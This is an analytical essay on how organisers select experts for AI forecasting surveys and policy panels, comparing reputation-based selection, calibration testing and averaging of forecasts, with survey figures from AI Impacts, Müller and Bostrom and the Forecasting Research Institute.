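### How organisers choose AI experts now

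The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. For the 2023 edition (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025), the team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The only criterion was one such paper, so a student with a single co-authored paper counted as much as a professor with 50,000 citations. Respondents could claim $50 regardless of their answers, and none took a test.

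Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, writes in its *FAQ* that this rule is a strength because it is more transparent than letting organisers judge who is an expert. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom chose some of their respondents by status. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed the 100 most cited living AI authors, of whom 29 replied, along with people from AI conferences and a Greek professional association. Respondents also rated their own expertise from 0 to 9, averaging 5.9 for the survey's questions about the future and 6.3 for technical work in AI. The survey's questions had no known answers, so nobody could check whether people with high self-ratings made better predictions.

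The Forecasting Research Institute chose experts more strictly for its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) wanted the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They invited highly cited AI researchers of different ages, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, and staff of AI companies and policy institutes. They also invited the people on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

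Invitees could recommend others, who had to meet one of the panel's other criteria or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers). This rule excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, and the computer scientists among them had a median of 7,100 citations.

The panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the US intelligence tournament. So the organisers chose one group for its prominence and another for its tested accuracy. They reward accuracy and ask both groups the same questions, which should eventually allow a direct comparison of the two ways of choosing people.

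Official bodies look for expertise and a balance of countries when they choose AI experts. The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to have expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, the General Assembly asked for 40 people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balanced by region and gender. About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The EU's accuracy requirement comes closest to selecting for good judgement, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test of accuracy.

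### Do senior researchers answer differently?

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows how many put the probability at 5% or more. Within each measure of seniority, the larger groups include the smaller ones.

| Respondents | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
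|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in the field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in the field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in the field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations, but less so for years in the field. The median respondent had worked in their area for about five years, so the figure for those with less experience must be around 61%, compared with 48% for those with at least 20 years. The table doesn't give group sizes, so it is hard to say how much of this gap is due to chance.

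Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected such machines. But each comparison split just over 200 people into four groups, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The wording of the question had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. Respondents got one wording or the other at random, so the group can't be well calibrated under both. Organisers should take at least as much care in wording the questions as in choosing the experts.

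Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed more. Müller and Bostrom asked them about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
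| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The most cited authors expected slower progress than people at the conferences on general intelligence did, and thought catastrophe was a third as likely. The answers don't show why. The leading scientists may have had a more realistic view of their own technology, or they may have been attached to the methods that had made them famous. It may also be that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to attend a conference about it.

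Grace and colleagues raise the same problem about their results. People who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave human extinction or a similar disaster a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. More thought presumably improves predictions, but people who are already worried also think about the subject more. Only outcomes can show which group is closer to the truth, and no one could score the forecasts after human extinction.

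### The case for choosing by reputation

People who prefer established experts first cite their knowledge of the subject. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the best placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop, but concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The 2022 existential risk tournament gives some support to the argument from subject knowledge, since AI specialists gave a higher probability than superforecasters did to the AI progress that happened.

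Some experts also have access to unpublished work. Staff at the leading AI companies may use a model months before the public does, and forecasting skill can't make up for not knowing that the model exists. This is a reason to choose people by where they work, since a highly cited professor may know less about unreleased systems than a junior engineer at one of these companies. Company staff are also hard to recruit. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the longitudinal panel's target group but only 8% of respondents.

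Legitimacy is another reason to choose well-known experts. A government is more likely to act on a report if it nominated some of the contributors and recognises their names. An anonymous panel of excellent forecasters might give better estimates but have no influence.

Selecting respondents by calibration score would be a mistake in a survey meant to show what a profession thinks, because the result would no longer describe the profession. Grace writes in the FAQ that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A survey of ordinary researchers can disprove that even if their forecasts are poor. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Whether to slow down depends partly on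 values, so their answers can't simply be marked right or wrong.

Much of the work of expert panels doesn't require estimating probabilities. The UN panel's job is to summarise and assess existing research. The EU's panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. Its members have to understand technical evaluations and notice when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion. A strong research record seems a reasonable guide to that ability, which most of the studies of calibration and accuracy didn't measure.

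This last argument holds for reviews of evidence that make no judgements of uncertainty, but few reviews avoid them altogether. When a panel calls a risk "unlikely" or states "high confidence" in a finding, readers depend on its members' calibration. Such wording also makes that calibration harder to check, because nobody can score "unlikely" without knowing what probability it stands for.

### The case for testing

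Calibration tests measure the skill an organiser wants, while a CV gives only indirect evidence of it. Testing is also fairer to lesser-known people, such as a junior researcher or civil servant who judges uncertainty well but may have no other way to show it.

No AI risk elicitation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored its experts on seed questions and weighted their answers by the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists resolved forecasts among the things the field lacks, so there is little data for measuring anyone's calibration. It recommends more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

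The longitudinal panel comes closest to a test with seed questions. For many quantities, members give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, so half of the true values should fall between the outer two. The organisers can therefore score calibration as well as accuracy, but it will take time. If a member's ranges contain the truth only 30% of the time instead of 50%, the organisers would need about 37 unrelated questions, by a standard power calculation, to have an 80% chance of showing that this member is overconfident.

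A single result can settle little about experts' calibration, even when it separates their scores widely. In 2025 the panel's organisers asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If the organisers score the answer as yes, the first group's Brier scores on this question will be below 0.04 and the second group's will be above 0.49.

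That would be a very large gap, but some members of the first group may simply expect AI to do everything soon. To tell them apart from members with good judgement, the organisers need questions where AI progress was slower than expected.

### Selecting people or averaging them

An organiser with many candidates can try to pick the best experts, or ask a lot of people and combine their answers. A rough calculation shows how much each approach might help.

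If status is normally distributed, the top tenth of candidates are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If status correlates with accuracy at r, their expected advantage in accuracy is r × 1.755 standard deviations. For r, the table uses the pooled correlation from the six workshops (0.19 in favour of people with higher status) and the end of its interval most favourable to status (0.37). It also includes selection by a 15-question test, using the correlation of 0.60 estimated from DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters. For the gain from averaging, it uses the Forecasting Research Institute's measurement from the 2022 tournament.

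| Method | Calculation | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the top tenth by peer rating | 0.19 × 1.755 | 0.33 |
| The same, at the favourable end of the interval | 0.37 × 1.755 | 0.65 |
| Pick the top tenth by a 15-question test | 0.60 × 1.755 | 1.05 |
| Take the median of everyone's forecasts | Measured directly | About 1 |

By this estimate, taking the median improves accuracy about three times as much as picking people by reputation, and about as much as picking them by a fairly long test. The figures come from studies with different people and questions, and a standard deviation of accuracy differs in size between them. The figure for the test is probably too high, because all 15 questions were about the same experiment. All four rows are about accuracy, not calibration.

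The main comparison still holds within a single study. Among DellaVigna and Pope's academics, averaging forecasts nearly halved the error, while choosing people by citations would not have reduced it.

The two approaches also work together. An organiser who invites ten eminent people and takes the median of their answers gets most of the benefit of averaging. Reputation then does harm only if it brings together people who make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone is equally accurate, with errors of variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of n people then has a variance of

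σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the average of ten people's estimates has a typical error 74% as large as one person's. Adding 90 more people of the same kind reduces this only to 71%, while replacing the original ten with ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 61%. So organisers who already have ten members should look for people who think differently from those members, even if they are less eminent.

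Inviting people from more fields may not be enough to get a range of views. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, with few significant differences between the groups. Most of the disagreement was between individuals. An organiser might learn more about how candidates' views differ by asking them a few questions about AI than by looking at their job titles.

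### What equal weights do to a panel's uncertainty

If the experts are overconfident, combining their whole distributions with equal weights can also improve calibration. Murphy and colleagues found that individual experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. The combined distribution therefore has a standard deviation about 1.4 (1/√0.49) times that of a typical expert.

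A decision maker who consults one prominent expert will therefore see much less uncertainty than exists among prominent experts in general. Giving several experts equal weight restores that uncertainty without requiring the organiser to know who is right. It also avoids the harm that weighting by citations did in the early health effects panel of the nuclear accident study.

Equal weights do not correct shared errors, such as the low forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament. A wider distribution makes such an error less damaging by giving the true value more probability, but its centre is still wrong. Performance weights would help only if some members were more accurate on the seed questions for reasons that also applied to the target questions.

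### Would prominent AI experts agree to a test?

Hundreds of prominent AI experts joined the longitudinal panel knowing that accuracy would affect their rewards, which is evidence against organisers' occasional worry that well-known people will refuse to be scored. Only one of 124 participants in the 2010 workshops withheld their estimates, but this is weaker evidence because the participants were life scientists and most were not famous.

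Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the organisers' lists took part, along with 61 of the 719 computer scientists. It is hard to tell how much the scoring put people off, because each survey also took the typical expert 44 minutes. The most famous people were not especially reluctant, since the highly cited computer scientists who responded had an average of 120,000 citations, not far below the 148,000 among those invited.

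AI Impacts' survey took about 16 minutes and didn't score respondents, yet people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as people in general. So busy people may decline whether or not there is a test. An organiser can make a test easier to accept by promising to keep individual scores private, since the scores can be used to weight answers without being published.

### Writing seed questions about AI

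Good seed questions on AI are hard to write, as the longitudinal panel has found. Its organisers dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because too many people had misunderstood it. For another question, they told members that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours. A later revision of the source paper gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the midpoint of 4.1% is about double the earlier figure, so an expert can hardly be faulted for getting that question wrong.

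AI also changes so fast that relevant results can come out while a survey is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which respondents predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The evaluator METR, whose measurements will settle the question, published a new result on 8 May, before the survey closed. Anyone who answered after that could use the new result, an advantage unrelated to judgement.

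Benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and their problem sets may change between the forecast and the result. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so 20 questions about them may provide no more information than a handful of unrelated questions.

Burgman and colleagues' advice to test experts on unpublished data would suit AI well, because companies and evaluators often have test results that they plan to release within weeks. An organiser could ask experts to estimate these results during a two-day workshop and score the estimates soon afterwards. Questions about costs, electricity use, security incidents or how often people use a product would make the test less dependent on benchmarks. The test should also include some areas where progress has been disappointing, because otherwise it will mostly reward optimism about technology.

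### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The most serious objection to choosing experts by their accuracy on short-term questions is that it may be no guide to whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected advanced AI soon were also about as accurate about events in 2025 as people who expected it much later.

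The near-zero correlation has two possible explanations. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to questions about the end of the century, or it may carry over, but there is so little evidence about the distant future that good forecasters disagree about it as much as bad ones do. Either way, choosing the most accurate participants would have made little difference to the tournament's estimates of long-term risk.

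Selecting people for their knowledge of AI rather than their forecasting record would have raised the estimated risk about eightfold. Grace and colleagues note that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions, so the scores so far don't justify preferring either estimate.

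Questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which are practically the same. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which are bad for both groups but somewhat less so for the specialists. Only a large number of such questions could show which group judges small probabilities better.

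Testing is still useful despite this limit. Most AI risk panels also have to answer questions about the next few years, such as how soon a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and seed questions are much more like these than like a question about extinction by 2100. If an expert's ranges for next year are far too narrow, the organiser also has a reason to doubt their ranges for the end of the century. No test can yet show who is right about extinction, but an organiser can at least publish the specialists' and the forecasters' estimates separately, so that readers see how much the results depend on who was asked.
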